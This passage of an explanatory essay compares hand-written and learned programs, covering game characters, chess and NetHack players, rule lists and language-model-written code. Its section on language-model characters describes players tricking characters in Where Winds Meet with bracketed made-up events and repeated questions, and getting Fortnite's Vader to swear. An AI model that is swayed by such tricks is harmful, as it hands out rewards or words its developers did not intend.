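People at Monolith wrote the actions for opening doors, kicking them and diving through windows, along with their preconditions and costs, and level designers put the window there. Nobody wrote the rule "if the player holds the door shut, try kicking it, then go through the window". The program worked out that order from the actions it had been given, but it could not have invented a new action, such as talking the player into opening the door.

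Group behaviour is a better example of something nobody planned. Players saw the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* flank them, or attack from the side, but Orkin says the game contained no code for flanking. It had only simple instructions for groups, such as telling soldiers to move to safer or closer cover while one of them kept shooting. If a wall stood between a soldier and the nearest available cover, the soldier had to go around it and could end up beside the player.

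The dialogue made these movements look deliberate. The last survivor of a group might call for reinforcements, although the game had no way of sending any. The level was laid out so that the player would soon meet more enemies anyway, and the player would assume they had answered the call. A soldier with nowhere to hide would shout "I've got nowhere to go!", so that standing still didn't look stupid. The program decided what the soldiers would do before it chose their lines, but one player was impressed that they gave each other orders and then obeyed them. Monolith's staff had attached the lines to the code by hand, and it took them a lot of trial and error to stop soldiers from asking a badly mutilated colleague for a status report.

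Players supplied reasons for what characters did, much as ELIZA's users did for its replies. Khoo, Dunham and colleagues argue in *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques* that this is a reason to keep the program simple. Players often credit characters with more intelligence than they have, so extra complexity may add little. For example, according to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk*, the developers of *The Sims* had built a complicated model of which urinal a Sim would choose, based on who was already there and the Sim's personality. It didn't reliably give the results they wanted, so they replaced it with a random choice, and players were just as happy to invent explanations.

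None of these systems learns from play. The soldier in *F.E.A.R.* records that the door is blocked, which changes the next plan, but this record, like ELIZA's stored replies, is only an input to fixed rules. The program would not get better at choosing between doors and windows unless somebody at Monolith changed the action costs.

### Why studios keep written characters

Game characters are usually meant to give the player a good fight and then lose. Developers could build stronger opponents, and programs built to win at games have beaten the best human players. But Iwatani had his characters attack in waves, and Wright made his Sims less competent. Both designers made the characters worse at looking after their own interests because they thought people would enjoy the game more.

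Players also need to understand their opponents. Isla wanted *Halo 2* players to be able to tell themselves a story about each fight, for example that a grunt ran away because it was scared of the player's sword, then turned and fought when cornered. An enemy that won by a method the player couldn't follow might be cleverer, but it could easily seem to be cheating or acting at random, and the player would have nothing to learn from losing to it.

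Scripted characters are also easier to adjust than trained ones. If an enemy retreats too often in one scene of *Halo 2*, a designer can choose a style that forbids retreating there. If a trained model controlled the enemy, the designer might have to change the training and then check that the enemy still behaved the same elsewhere. A studio may make many such adjustments in the last weeks before a release, when a large unexpected change would be hardest to deal with.

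These reasons come mostly from people describing their own games, and cost and habit must matter too, since studios already employ people who know how to build behaviour trees. The written approach also has clear limits. Players memorised routes through *Pac-Man*, and a character can only respond to situations its designers prepared for. Orkin was pleased that players liked the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*, but noticed that many compared them to the marines in *Half-Life*, from 1998. He took this to mean that game AI had made little progress in seven years and, worse, that players seemed content with it.

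### Characters that use language models

Scripted characters are most obviously limited in conversation, since players can usually only pick from a few prepared lines. In 2025 several large games introduced characters that use a language model to answer freely, though developers still wrote most of what these characters could do.

In May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader to *Fortnite* as a character whom players could recruit to their team and talk to aloud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model produced his replies, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in an imitation of James Earl Jones, the actor who originally voiced Vader. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the imitation. Epic's developers still decided where Vader appeared, how players could recruit him and how he fought.

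Players soon got Vader to swear, and recordings spread online. Epic said it had changed the game within 30 minutes to prevent a repeat. Scripted dialogue would have avoided this problem, because the character could say only the lines written for it. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the US labour board, arguing that Epic had used AI to replace its members' work without first bargaining with the union. The complaint was about the generated voice, so better control over Vader's words would not have resolved it.

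*inZOI* is a life simulation similar to *The Sims* that the South Korean company Krafton released in an unfinished version in March 2025. Its optional Smart Zoi feature, which Krafton labelled experimental, helps characters decide what to do by running a small language model on the player's graphics card. The player can describe a character's personality in ordinary words, and the model uses that description when planning the character's day. People still made the activities and animations it chooses from, so a character described as a generous cook can cook and give only in ways that the developers built.

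The Chinese martial arts game *Where Winds Meet*, which came out worldwide in November 2025, lets players type messages to some of its minor characters and earn rewards by befriending them. The main story still uses scripted dialogue. Players quickly found ways to win these characters over without doing what the characters asked. Some typed made-up events in brackets, like stage directions, and the character responded as if the events had happened. Others repeated the end of each message back as a question until the character gave in. ELIZA used much the same technique to keep its users talking.

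A conventional quest is harder to trick this way. If a villager wants a lost ring, the program checks whether the ring is in the player's bag, whatever the player says. A language model that judges from the conversation alone can't verify the player's claim to have it. A studio can avoid the problem by having the model write the villager's lines while ordinary code checks for the ring and hands over the reward. This makes the villager safer to release, but a good argument for keeping the ring will have no effect unless a designer has allowed for one.

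## Hand-written and learned game players compared

Game characters are meant to entertain, but some programs are built only to win. Researchers can run these programs against each other thousands of times, or have them play the same game separately, and compare the scores. In chess, learned methods for judging positions have overtaken hand-written ones. In NetHack, a much longer game, hand-written programs easily beat learned ones in a public contest in 2021.

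### How a program chooses a move

Programs for games like chess and checkers usually look a few moves ahead and score the positions they could reach. The formula for the score is an evaluation function. An invented one for checkers has two features:

score = 5 × piece lead + 1 × move lead

The piece lead is the program's pieces minus the opponent's, and the move lead compares how many moves each side can make. A person chose the weights 5 and 1. Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

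| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Piece lead | Move lead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 | +2 | 7 |
| A | A2 | +1 | −4 | 1 |
| B | B1 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| B | B2 | 0 | +5 | 5 |

The best score is 7, but the program can get it only if the opponent plays A1. Minimax search assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. Move A is therefore worth 1 and move B is worth 3, so the program plays B. In a deeper search, it works back from the last positions in the same way, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

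The choice depends on the weights. If a piece counted for 10 points, the replies to A would score 12 and 6, so A would be worth 6 and the program would play it.

The program doesn't always have to score every position. If it has already found that B is worth 3 and then finds that A2 scores 1, it can skip A1 because A can't be worth more than 1. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move.

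### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 used minimax and usually looked at least three moves ahead, or further if there were captures to work out. In one version, Samuel used an evaluation function with four fixed features, including piece lead and mobility. He tried several sets of weights and kept the one whose choices agreed best with moves from published games.

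In another version, the program set most of the weights itself by comparing the formula's score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead. In the invented example, suppose the pieces are equal and the program has a move lead of 1, so the formula gives a score of 1, but looking ahead gives 3. The formula's score was too low, which suggests that the features in the program's favour, here mobility, deserve more weight. Samuel's program kept a running record of such differences and adjusted its weights after each move.

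Samuel supplied 38 features for this version, and the program used 16 at a time. When one seemed unhelpful, the program swapped it for another from the list. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features but had found no satisfactory way to do this. He also fixed the value of a piece lead by hand, because otherwise the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

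The program started with equal weights and played extremely badly. After 28 games, people described it as "a better-than-average player", though it still couldn't win with two kings against one. The version that kept its weights fixed and memorised positions reached only the level of a good novice. It was better in the opening, while the version that learned weights was better in the middle of the game. Both versions learned something, so this wasn't a clean test of hand-written against learned play.

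### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that people created or tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. Some features were very specific. For example, a rook is usually worth more on a column with no pawns in its way, and Deep Blue gave a rook about half that extra value if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn. The team considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

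The team used automatic tools in two places. One tool searched for features whose weights seemed to make little difference, which people then examined and redesigned. The other compared the program's choices with expert moves to tune the weights for the pawns sheltering the king. The comparison showed that the hand-set weights were too low, and the team raised them before the match. Deep Thought, an earlier machine built by some of the same people, had relied more on data. Its developers adjusted its evaluation in 1988 using about 868 grandmaster games, according to *DT eval tune*, a note accompanying the original software.

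Human chess knowledge probably helped Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, although the program is often cited as an example of computing power beating such knowledge. When it lost to him in 1996, it could already examine 50 to 100 million positions a second. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, but spent most of their own time on the evaluation function, adding features to fix problems they had seen in the 1996 games. The extra chips probably helped too, and a six-game match is too short to show how much each change contributed.

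### Stockfish replaces its written evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess program, provides a much better test, because its developers measure each change over thousands of games. They report differences in Elo, a rating scale on which a player who leads by d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%.

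Until 2020, Stockfish used an evaluation function with features that experts had written from chess concepts such as king safety. Its developers tested and tuned the weights on Fishtest, a system that plays trial games on volunteers' computers. In a tuning run, Fishtest changes many weights slightly, plays games with the different values and moves the weights towards the values that do better.

This version was already far stronger than any person. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary computer, could give the human champion 1,000 times as much thinking time and still play equally well. It was also 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost in 2017 to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

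In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, a formula with many learned weights. Like Samuel's program, it learned to make its score for a position match the result of looking ahead, using millions of positions that a program had already searched. After each move it recalculates only the parts that have changed, so it is fast enough for an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports the gains, and its *Remove classical evaluation* reports the loss from deleting the old formula in 2023.

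| Change | Effect on rating | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Use the network, one processor thread | +93 | 60,000 |
| Use the network, eight threads | +89 | 40,000 |
| Delete the written evaluation, three tests | −2.35, −1.74 and −1.70 | 100,000 each |

A gain of 93 rating points means scoring about 63% against the old version. Stockfish kept both the hand-written and learned evaluations for three years, though by the end it used the hand-written one only when one side was so far ahead that speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind. But it made up about a quarter of the program's code, and they no longer thought the two rating points it added justified maintaining it, so they removed it in Stockfish 16.1.

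*Syzygy tablebases*, part of Stockfish's documentation, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind the network. The original gap was 93 points, but the developers stopped improving the hand-written evaluation in 2020 and kept improving the networks, so the 2020 tests are a fairer comparison of the two methods.

### What people still write in Stockfish

People still write Stockfish's search, which decides which moves to examine and how deeply. Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that can't matter, but Stockfish also skips many that probably don't. Stockfish's search code from 2025 includes this limit on how many moves to consider before it skips the remaining quiet ones, roughly those that don't capture anything:

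limit = (3 + d²) / (2 − i)

Here d is the remaining search depth, counting each player's turn separately, and i is 1 if the player's position has been improving and 0 otherwise. At depth 4, the limit is 19 if the position has been improving and 9 if it hasn't (the code rounds down). People wrote this formula, but other parts of the code contain numbers that look more like the results of automatic tuning, such as 0.5786 and 1.6752, the limits on one adjustment to thinking time.

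*Update Elo estimates for terms in search* (VandeVondele, 2020) estimates that one group of rules for skipping moves near the end of a search adds about 200 Elo points. This is more than twice the network's first gain, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the network replaced an evaluation function that was already good, while the tests of search rules measured the effect of having a rule at all.

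The value of a rule also depends on the rest of the search. VandeVondele found that another pruning rule had risen in value from about 30 points to 50 in a year and a half. Only some numbers in its code had changed, and he attributed the increase to changes elsewhere. Stockfish's developers, like XCON's, can't judge a rule by itself, but they can test each change with thousands of games.

People also choose what the network receives as input. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added information about which pieces are under threat, and the project reports a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. Version 19, also from 2026, added features for pairs of pawns and gained up to another 44 points. Both versions included other improvements, so the new inputs account for only part of these gains. The network behind version 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela,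 a chess program that learned by playing against itself.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a dungeon game that draws its world with letters and symbols. The player has to go down about 50 levels, find an amulet and escape with it. Each game has a new dungeon, and a player whose character dies has to start over. A winning game can take more than 100,000 steps.

In 2021 researchers held a contest to compare hand-written players with learned ones. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions over 144 days. The organisers offered separate prizes for programs that made substantial use of a neural network and for those that used none. In the final round, each submission played 4,096 games with a rotating selection of characters. The organisers ranked programs first by games won,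 then by median score and then by mean score.

No program won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry with a neural network. RAPH was itself largely hand-written. Its network controlled fighting, while written rules handled eating, exploring and carrying equipment. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a gap of more than four times between hand-written and neural players, perhaps because it leaves out mixed entries like RAPH.

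AutoAscend uses a form of behaviour tree. It explores until it sees a monster, then fights, and stops fighting if it urgently needs to heal. In a fight, it scores 34 possible actions, such as moving or attacking in each direction, and takes the highest-scoring one. It eats safe, fresh corpses first, then stored rations when hungry. If it is fainting, it prays, but no more than once every 500 turns.

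The organisers gave several reasons for the gap:

- People could easily write long strategies, such as finding a particular town, but learning programs had trouble discovering them from single keystrokes.
- Points were rare, so a learning program had little to tell it which of its many earlier actions had helped.
- There was no clear way to give a learning program the advice that human players had collected, such as the strength of each kind of armour.
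- Hand-written programs could use connections between events far apart in a game.

These explanations are plausible, but the contest didn't test them separately. Most of the learning entries also started from one of two example programs that used similar methods, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of learning. More computing power was not enough to close the gap. For the best fully learned entry, the company Kakao Brain trained several players for 10 billion steps each, using 16 graphics processors and 224 processor cores.

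The scoring also rewarded play that could not win the game. Some teams improved their median scores by keeping weak characters on the top level, where they could collect points in relative safety until they starved. Even AutoAscend's median was poor by human standards, since winning human games average nearly 7 million points. An earlier hand-written program, BotHack, had won an older version of NetHack, but *LuckyMera* (2023) notes that it mostly relied on an exploit that no longer works.

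Piterbarg and colleagues later recorded AutoAscend's games and the strategy it was following at each moment, then trained neural networks to imitate it. Their best network more than doubled the median score of earlier fully learned players trained only on recorded games. Even with larger networks and more data, however, they did not match AutoAscend.

### Language models on NetHack in 2026

Language models can draw on advice about NetHack from their training text, so they don't have to discover everything about the game by playing. In 2026, researchers are using them to play it and giving them tools for keeping track of a long game.

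In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, played up to five games in a row in the same dungeon. The software recorded every observation and action in a file that the agent could search with its own code. Agents with the file scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same kind of agent without it. The best score was 25.7% in a single game and 40.8% within a series of five, compared with a previous best published score of 20.6%.

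These percentages come from records of human games. A score of 25.7% means the agent reached a point from which about a quarter of human players went on to win. The agent's own chance of winning may have been much lower, because it could have reached that depth with worse equipment than those players.

These results don't show whether the agents have overtaken AutoAscend. AutoAscend's 5,300 points is a median score over thousands of games, while 25.7% and 40.8% are the best results on a different measure. The 40.8% result also benefited from earlier attempts at the same dungeon. Fox and colleagues compared their agents only with other language-model agents. Scoring AutoAscend on the new measure would be an easy way to find out more.

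Other researchers are training language models on NetHack itself. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes an agent that plays the game using skills written as code. The agent learns first from examples and then from rewards in the game, and its main measure of progress is the one Fox and colleagues used.

### StarCraft tournaments

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time, with much of the map hidden. Programs have played the original game in an annual tournament since 2010. Hand-written programs did well for years, although many kept a record of which openings had beaten which opponents. Samsung's SAIDA, which was mostly hand-written, won in 2018. It finished ahead of Facebook's CherryPi, which combined hand-written tactics with a learned model for changing its build plan.

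DeepMind's AlphaStar showed in 2019 that learning could also work in such a long game, reaching Grandmaster level in the sequel, *StarCraft II*, and ranking above 99.8% of active human players. It first imitated a large collection of human games, then trained for 44 days against many versions of itself on specialised chips. It played a different game and never entered the tournament, so its results don't show how it would have done against SAIDA. But they do suggest that learning can handle long games with delayed rewards more easily when developers have human examples and a lot of computing power.

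### Does computing power eventually win?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". By general methods he means search and learning. He says researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps in the short term, but methods that can use more computation eventually win because computing keeps getting cheaper. Chess is one of his main examples. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) summarises the chess case as brute-force search on special hardware beating programs based on knowledge.

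Deep Blue is a weaker example than Sutton's essay suggests, because it combined fast search with thousands of hand-written features. Stockfish supports his argument better. A neural network replaced its hand-written evaluation a year after the essay, and the developers could delete years of expert work with almost no loss of playing strength.

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks disagreed within a week. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) argued that learning often moves the human work elsewhere instead of removing it. In image recognition, for example, people design networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks also objected that the essay ignored the cost of all that computing. Stockfish partly supports his first point, since people still choose the network's inputs and write valuable search rules. Sutton could reply that search is one of his general methods, but Stockfish's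 rules for skipping moves contain a lot of detail that people worked out by testing the rules on chess.

The NetHack results are consistent with both views. Sutton expects human knowledge to help in the short term, so a win for hand-written programs in 2021 doesn't refute him. But he sets no deadline for that advantage to end, so it is hard to say what result would. The language models that have since made progress on NetHack are general systems that use enormous amounts of computing, as he would predict. They also depend on what people have written about the game, so their results don't show that computing could have replaced that knowledge.

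The difference between chess and NetHack probably has more to do with feedback than with how much knowledge each game requires. A chess program can play millions of short games and get a clear result from each, and volunteers supply the computers for Stockfish. No program in the NetHack contest ever won the game, so none could learn from a win. With 144 days and a limited budget, a team that knew the game well could do better by writing its knowledge into the program by hand.

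## Programs that are partly written and partly learned

In Stockfish, it is fairly easy to tell which parts people wrote and which came from data. This is harder when an algorithm produces readable rules, a neural network learns to imitate ELIZA, or a language model writes a program. It still helps to ask who chose the structure and who or what set the numbers, and to apply the working test of whether different examples would have changed the program's behaviour without a person editing it.

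### Short rule lists from an algorithm

These rules predict whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A probation officer could have written this list from experience. In fact a program called CORELS produced it from the records of people in Broward County, Florida, as Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, explain. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

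score = share of training cases that the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty that people choose. The final "otherwise" doesn't count as a rule. With a λ of 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it prevents more than five mistakes per 1,000 people.

There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS rules out large groups of them together. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 330 of 1,000 people wrong, for a score of 0.330 + 0.015 = 0.345. The program then tries two other rules as the start of a new list, and these already get 340 people wrong. Later rules apply only to people the first two didn't cover, so they can't correct those mistakes, and each one adds to the penalty. Every list that starts this way therefore scores at least 0.340 + 0.010 = 0.350, and CORELS can skip them all. Unlike ID3, the program that grew the weather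 tree, CORELS continues until it has proved that no list has a lower score on the training data. It can usually do this within about ten minutes.

Angelino and colleagues compared these lists with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, and the company that sells it keeps its formula secret. The lists are only a few lines long, and anyone can apply them without a calculator. On people whose data was not used in training, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, so COMPAS had no measurable advantage. Neither is very accurate, since always predicting that a person would not reoffend would have been right about 54% of the time.

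People picked the features and age bands for the lists, limited each rule to two conditions and set λ. The algorithm chose the rules, their order and the predictions. When the researchers let it use only age and prior convictions, it produced the same list in all ten of its training runs. Any two runs shared eight-ninths of their training records, so the matching lists are little evidence that the program fails the working test of whether different examples change the result. Records from a place where older people reoffended more often could easily have produced another list.

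Angelino and colleagues also used a points score for New York police as a comparison. It helps an officer decide whether to search someone for a weapon. A suspicious object counts for 3 points, a suspicious bulge for 1, and sights or sounds of criminal activity for 1. Other researchers had made the score by reducing a statistical model from 7,705 variables to 98, keeping the three with the largest weights, and rounding those weights to whole numbers. The score is partly learned, like the Ottawa ankle rules, but it has the same form as a spam filter whose author chose the points by hand.

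### A neural network trained on ELIZA's conversations

A neural network can also learn to behave like a hand-authored program. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) studied this using ELIZA and the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

They first worked out on paper how a transformer, which processes text in a series of layers, could carry out ELIZA's procedure. For the template (0 YOU 0 ME), one layer could check whether the text matches the first symbol, the next whether it matches the first two, and so on. The same layers would check every other template in parallel. Later steps would choose a reply and copy the right words into it. The researchers left some calculations unspecified, so this was only a design. If somebody completed it and set all the weights by hand, the result would be a hand-authored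 neural network.

They then trained transformers, starting from random weights, on 100,000 artificial conversations whose "words" were the 26 letters of the alphabet. Software randomly generated 32 templates and their replies, then produced conversations that followed ELIZA's rules. The networks learned to predict ELIZA's side from the conversations, without access to the script.

The networks soon learned to pick the correct reply rule almost every time, but took longer to learn to copy the user's words accurately. A network can copy by counting positions, taking the fourth word and then the fifth. It can also find the words it has just produced in the user's message and copy whatever comes next, but this can go wrong when the message repeats itself. Suppose the network is copying "c d e c d f" and has just produced the second "c d". If it matches only the last two words, it finds "c d"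 twice in the message, followed once by "e" and once by "f", and it may copy "e" instead of "f".

The training data affected which method a network learned. Networks trained on messages with little repetition mostly matched words instead of counting positions, and did much worse on repetitive messages. A network trained on moderately repetitive messages relied more on position and performed best across different kinds of text.

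The networks also kept track of their place in the conversation differently from ELIZA. ELIZA records which reply in a template's list comes next. Friedman and colleagues tested the networks by changing an earlier reply in a conversation to a different item from the list. The networks almost always continued from the changed reply, so their place was determined by the text of the conversation. When the researchers replaced a reply based on a stored remark with a stock one, the networks usually returned to the same remark the next time, whereas ELIZA would have moved on to the next stored remark.

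The networks pass the working test because conversations from another script would have given them different weights. They learned their behaviour, even though fixed rules produced every reply in the training data. The experiment doesn't show that commercial chatbots use the same methods, because the researchers studied only small networks and meaningless strings of letters.

### Rule-based programs that language models write

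Language models can produce the kind of rules that programmers used to write by hand. One example comes from planners, programs that search for a series of actions that leads to a goal, like the one that controls the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* A planner works faster with a heuristic, a formula that estimates how many actions remain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used language models to generate these heuristics in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*.

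The researchers gave language models descriptions of eight types of problem, with two training problems of each type as examples, and asked for heuristics written in Python. For each type, a model wrote 25 versions, and software kept the one that solved the most training problems. For problems that involve rearranging stacks of blocks, the model DeepSeek R1 wrote a heuristic that a programmer might well have written. It adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block under two others adds 5.

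R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 new problems, most of them much larger than the training problems. A standard general-purpose heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. The best heuristics from conventional machine learning solved 371 in a faster planner. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete game-playing programs. Software ran each version in the game and reported illegal moves and the reward, and the model revised the code. This took an average of 89 rounds per game. The finished programs were ordinary Python and ran without a language model.

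| Player | Average reward in 16 one-player games (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |

The code played much better than the model that wrote it. Its average was also slightly higher than GPT-5.2's because it won by larger margins, though it beat GPT-5.2 in only three games, lost in five and tied in eight. Testing GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640, while running the code cost almost nothing. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table.

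A language model can also write just part of a game-playing program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model writes a simulator from a game's rules and some sample play, and an ordinary search program uses the simulator to look ahead. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that this combination won 29 games to 1 at Connect Four against the same language model choosing moves on its own. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the structure of a controller and a numerical method sets its numbers. SpamAssassin's developers divided the work similarly, except that people wrote the rules.

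In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models wrote and revised programs that competed in games, and the best model did not win a single round against an expert's hand-written program. The models' code also became messy and repetitive as they revised it, much as R1's rules had at Digital. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

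### Is code hand-authored if no person wrote it?

The game players in *AutoHarness* are a product of machine learning, although what was learned is code in a text file, not a set of weights. People chose the games, the feedback and the limit on revisions, but the language model wrote the rules, so the players aren't hand-authored. They also pass the working test, since feedback from a different game would have led to different code without a person editing it.

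The planning heuristics are closer to the border between written and learned programs. The language model received two training problems of each type before writing any code, but no feedback on how well its code worked. Software used the full set of training problems only to select one of 25 finished versions. Much of the code's content probably came from the model's earlier training on other text.

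Suppose a small company asks a language model for a payroll program and uses the first version it gets. The test for a learned program is more useful if it counts only examples of the task itself. Almost any code from a language model would pass if training text counted too, since different text might have led the model to write different code. Nobody supplied examples of payrolls, so the payroll program fails the narrower test. It isn't hand-authored either, because no person chose its rules. It is a rule-based program written by a learned one, and neither older category fits it well. If a programmer checks the code and rewrites some of the tax rules, those parts become hand-authored.

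Code from a language model runs like any other code, and a person can read and change it, but there may be nobody to ask about it. When R1 made a mistake, McDermott could ask the expert who had supplied the rule what should have happened. Corrêa and colleagues asked the models to include comments explaining their assumptions. These comments help, but they are also generated text and may not reflect how a particular number got into the code.

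### Written instructions to language models

People also write rules for language models in ordinary language. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's messages, such as an instruction to a shop's chatbot never to mention competitors.

A system prompt resembles ELIZA's script in that people write both as text for a general program to read. When a user's input matches a keyword and template in the script, ELIZA must use one of the listed replies. A language model instead turns the prompt and the conversation into numbers, then uses its learned weights to calculate how likely each possible next word is. An instruction not to mention competitors changes those probabilities, but the model has no separate step that checks the reply for a competitor's name and blocks it. If the instruction reduced the chance of a mention from 20% to 0.1% per conversation, a chatbot that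 had a million such conversations would still mention a competitor in about 1,000 of them.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a test of how well five models followed many instructions at once. Each model had to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words. With 80 or more rules, almost no essay obeyed them all. This measure is strict, because a model with a 95% chance of obeying each of 80 rules, independently of the others, would obey all of them in fewer than 2% of essays. A few lines of ordinary code could check an essay against all 160 rules without missing one.

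Some companies also use written principles in training. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, a long document describing the values and behaviour it wants them to have. Claude uses the document to produce material that helps train later models, including example conversations and rankings of responses. The text affects behaviour through the model's weights, so changing a sentence would not by itself change a model that had already finished training. The company mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, because it thinks this will help models deal with situations nobody foresaw. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious dangers, and warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

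When a step is compulsory, developers can put it in ordinary code. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents based on language models, found that the agents lost track of required steps and sent customers back to steps they had finished. Since February 2026 its system has let developers write a fixed sequence that the software executes, leaving other decisions to the model. Salesforce says in *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* that it turns words such as "always" and "never" into executable logic. The guide is a sales document, not a test of how well the system works, but the principle is sound, because code that requires an order number for a refund will enforce that rule however persuasive the customer is.

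### Who or what supplied each part

| Program | Structure | Numbers | Rules or other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule list | People chose the form and the algorithm chose the length | People set the age bands and penalty | The algorithm selected and ordered the rules |
| Police points score | People chose to add points for three signs | A calculation set them and people rounded them | A calculation ranked the signs |
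| Network trained on ELIZA's conversations | People designed the layers | Training | Training, on conversations from randomly generated rules |
| Planning heuristics | Language model | Language model | Language model, with training problems selecting the version |
| *AutoHarness* game players | Language model | Language model | Language model, using feedback from the games |
| *Code to Control* controllers | Language model | Numerical method | Language model |
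| Chatbot with a system prompt | People designed the network | Training | People wrote the prompt and training supplied the rest |
| Service agent with fixed steps | People designed the network and the sequence | Training set the model's weights | People wrote the steps and the model words the replies |

The working test can give different results for different parts of the same program. Training the service agent's model on different text might change how it words a refusal, but it would not change the order of the fixed steps.

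### Isn't hand-tuning also a form of learning?

A game designer who adjusts a character after watching people play is also using experience to improve a program. Suppose the designer watches 20 people fight the castle guard, decides that it runs away too early, and lowers its fleeing threshold from 25% to 20% health. A program could instead try every threshold from 10% to 40% in simulated fights and keep the one that brought the average fight closest to 30 seconds. If the best threshold was also 20%, the two guards would be identical, so it may seem arbitrary to call only one of them learned.

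The difference is that the program applied a fixed procedure, while the designer had to decide what the fights meant. Other fights could have led the program to another number without anyone making a new decision. Another designer who watched the same 20 people might have left the limit alone and moved a wall, or decided that short fights were more fun.

The working test should therefore be corrected to count an edit as a person's only if the person decided what to change. A designer could follow a fixed procedure by hand, lowering the limit by one point whenever a fight was too short and raising it whenever a fight was too long. That would be machine learning done slowly, even though a person typed in every change. Similarly, the weather tree would still be learned if somebody worked through ID3's calculations with a pencil. Many cases are mixed, as when Stockfish's developers wrote an evaluation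 function and used trial games to tune its weights.

Experts' rules come from experience too, which is another form of the objection. The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules had learned from years of treating patients. The program itself learned nothing from those patients and contained only what the doctors managed to put into words. R1's experts left out exceptions that they handled correctly every day. A learning algorithm can pick up some of these exceptions from examples, but it can also pick up mistakes and coincidences in the examples, and it can't explain its choices as an expert can.

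How a program gets its rules and numbers affects how easily people can inspect it, though size and secrecy matter too. Anyone can read a CORELS list, but few people could take in XCON's 6,200 handwritten rules. Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS because its owner won't publish the formula. Both COMPAS and the lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black people than for white people. People can easily see from the lists that age and past convictions account for the difference, since the black people in the data tended to be younger and have longer records. Angelino and colleagues claim only that their lists are easier to argue about, not that they are fair.

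Learned behaviour can be harder to correct than to find. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the general explanation that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives". According to 9to5Mac, the habit began with rewards for creative metaphors in an optional "Nerdy" personality, and continued after the company withdrew that option. Part of the fix was a written instruction, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instructions for OpenAI's coding agent also ban mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Handwritten rules can be hard to correct too, as the shop's trouble with paint and glass showed, but they are at least possible to find. If ELIZA had kept mentioning goblins, somebody could have searched the script for the word and deleted the line.

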